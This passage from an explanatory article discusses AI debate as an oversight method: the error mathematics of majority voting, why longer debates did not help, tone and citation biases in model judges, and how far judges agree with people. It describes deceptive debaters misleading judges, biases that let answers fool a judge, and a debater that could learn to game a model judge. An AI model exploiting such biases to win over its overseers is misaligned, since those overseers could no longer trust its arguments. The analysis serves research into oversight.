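These figures imply an error rate of about 21% before voting. If e is the chance that one verdict is wrong and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is

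3e² − 2e³

With e at 0.21, this gives about 11%, but the actual error rate fell only to about 17%. Many of the judge's mistakes must therefore have recurred across votes, and voting cannot correct those.

The same formula shows that voting can increase errors. If a persuasive consultant misleads the judge 70% of the time on some question, a majority vote of three will be wrong 78% of the time. This may be why voting slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy.

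Using different models for the votes may not help much either. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and ordinary language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. For small judges, reasoning seems a better use of computation than extra votes. On the hardest conversations that Jayarao and colleagues tested, combining several verdicts tripled Qwen3-4B's computation and raised its accuracy from 60.1% to 61.7%. Reasoning before a single verdict raised accuracy to 78.8% and used less than twice the original computation.

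Khan and colleagues also tried teaching the judge. Four example debates in the prompt raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six points. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 debates between people improved its judging when it learned only to name the correct answer, but worsened it when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. Unlike voting, these methods need debates with known answers.

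### Why longer debates did not help

Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, and model judges were most accurate after one or two, even though more rounds give the honest debater more chances to expose a falsehood. GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly worse after the second round.

The researchers suggested that the incorrect debater becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that GPT-4-Turbo, as the preference model, gave candidate arguments for the wrong answer lower probabilities in later rounds. A simpler explanation is that the weaker judge lost track of a longer transcript. The correct debater may also have run out of good quotations, since it often failed to find the best ones.

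The debates stayed at three rounds because debaters need one to make their case, one to attack and one to reply, and because human judges in the earlier New York University study had tended to end debates too soon. In the survey, 44% of the judges said more than three rounds would be useful, but nobody tested whether extra rounds made people more accurate. Letting GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters between rounds lowered the model judges' accuracy.

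In consultancy, by contrast, both correct and incorrect consultants became less persuasive with more rounds, and accuracy rose. The researchers thought repeated questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with whatever the consultant said.

### The same prompt for both sides

Debaters with correct and incorrect answers receive the same instructions, apart from the answer they have to defend. This keeps concessions from inflating the judge's accuracy. It also keeps the judge from scoring well by detecting the prompt instead of evaluating the arguments. If only the incorrect debater received advice on deception, its writing might differ in some small way that the judge could learn to recognise.

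Developers also couldn't use different prompts in practice, because without knowing the correct answer they couldn't tell which debater should get which prompt. The drawback of identical prompts is that researchers can't give the incorrect side extra help, even when a model argues so weakly for falsehoods that the debate becomes a poor test of the judge.

### Tone, citations and other kinds of evidence

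The QuALITY rules don't address emotional tone, which still biases newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested this with answers from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judge biases, for which GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary language models from 2026 showed the same bias at least as strongly as older ones. Some of the rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, which would be a fair reason to reject them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise reported severe biases of many kinds in most of the judges tested, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was susceptible to several.

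Telling the judge to ignore a bias does not reliably remove it. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge in their tests to ignore the order of the answers, yet all eight decision models still favoured a position. The instruction about quotations probably worked better because each quotation carried a label for the judge to look for, whereas emotional arguments are not labelled in a transcript.

Labels of this kind are harder to provide when no single text settles the question. Khan and colleagues suggested that debaters could use simulators in mathematics, experimental data in physics, and trusted sources elsewhere. In a debate about a program, a tool could run the program on an input that a critic claims makes it fail. This would expose false counterexamples, which a judge now has to take on trust. For a formal proof, a tool could look up whether a cited theorem exists.

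Debates about scientific literature would be more difficult than debates about a story. A program could check that a paper exists and contains a quoted sentence, but selective quotation would be a bigger problem. Both QuALITY debaters can read the whole 7,000-token story, whereas a debater may never find the one study that contradicts an opponent's claim. Models also know things that they can't trace to any source.

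Without such checks, honest debaters may do better to leave citations out. Lukassen and colleagues found that attaching an invented citation to the worse answer raised the typical decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, while attaching one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models counted a citation against whichever answer had it. Ordinary language models from 2026 also tended to turn against the better answer when it had a citation. Distrusting these citations may be sensible, since they were fake and some were implausible, but the researchers did not test real ones.

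### How closely judges agree with people

Developers who replace a human judge with a model also need to know whether the model responds to arguments as people do. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on more than 600 annotated debate speeches. The annotations reflect qualities such as argument strength, organisation and tone. Larger models came close to individual people's judgements in some respects, but their overall pattern of judging differed substantially. A debater trained against such a model could therefore learn to write speeches that the model rates more highly than people would. The benchmark measures how judges rate speech quality, so it does not show whether they would pick the correct side of a debate.

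Agreement figures from other benchmarks need careful reading. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with people 85% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.48. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Norman and colleagues attributed the difference to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (either answer or a tie). But with that p_e, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the remaining difference probably arises because the 85% excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

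A judge's agreement with people is also a poor guide to whether it can recognise a correct answer. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. A developer who chose a debate judge by its agreement with people could therefore choose one of the least accurate.
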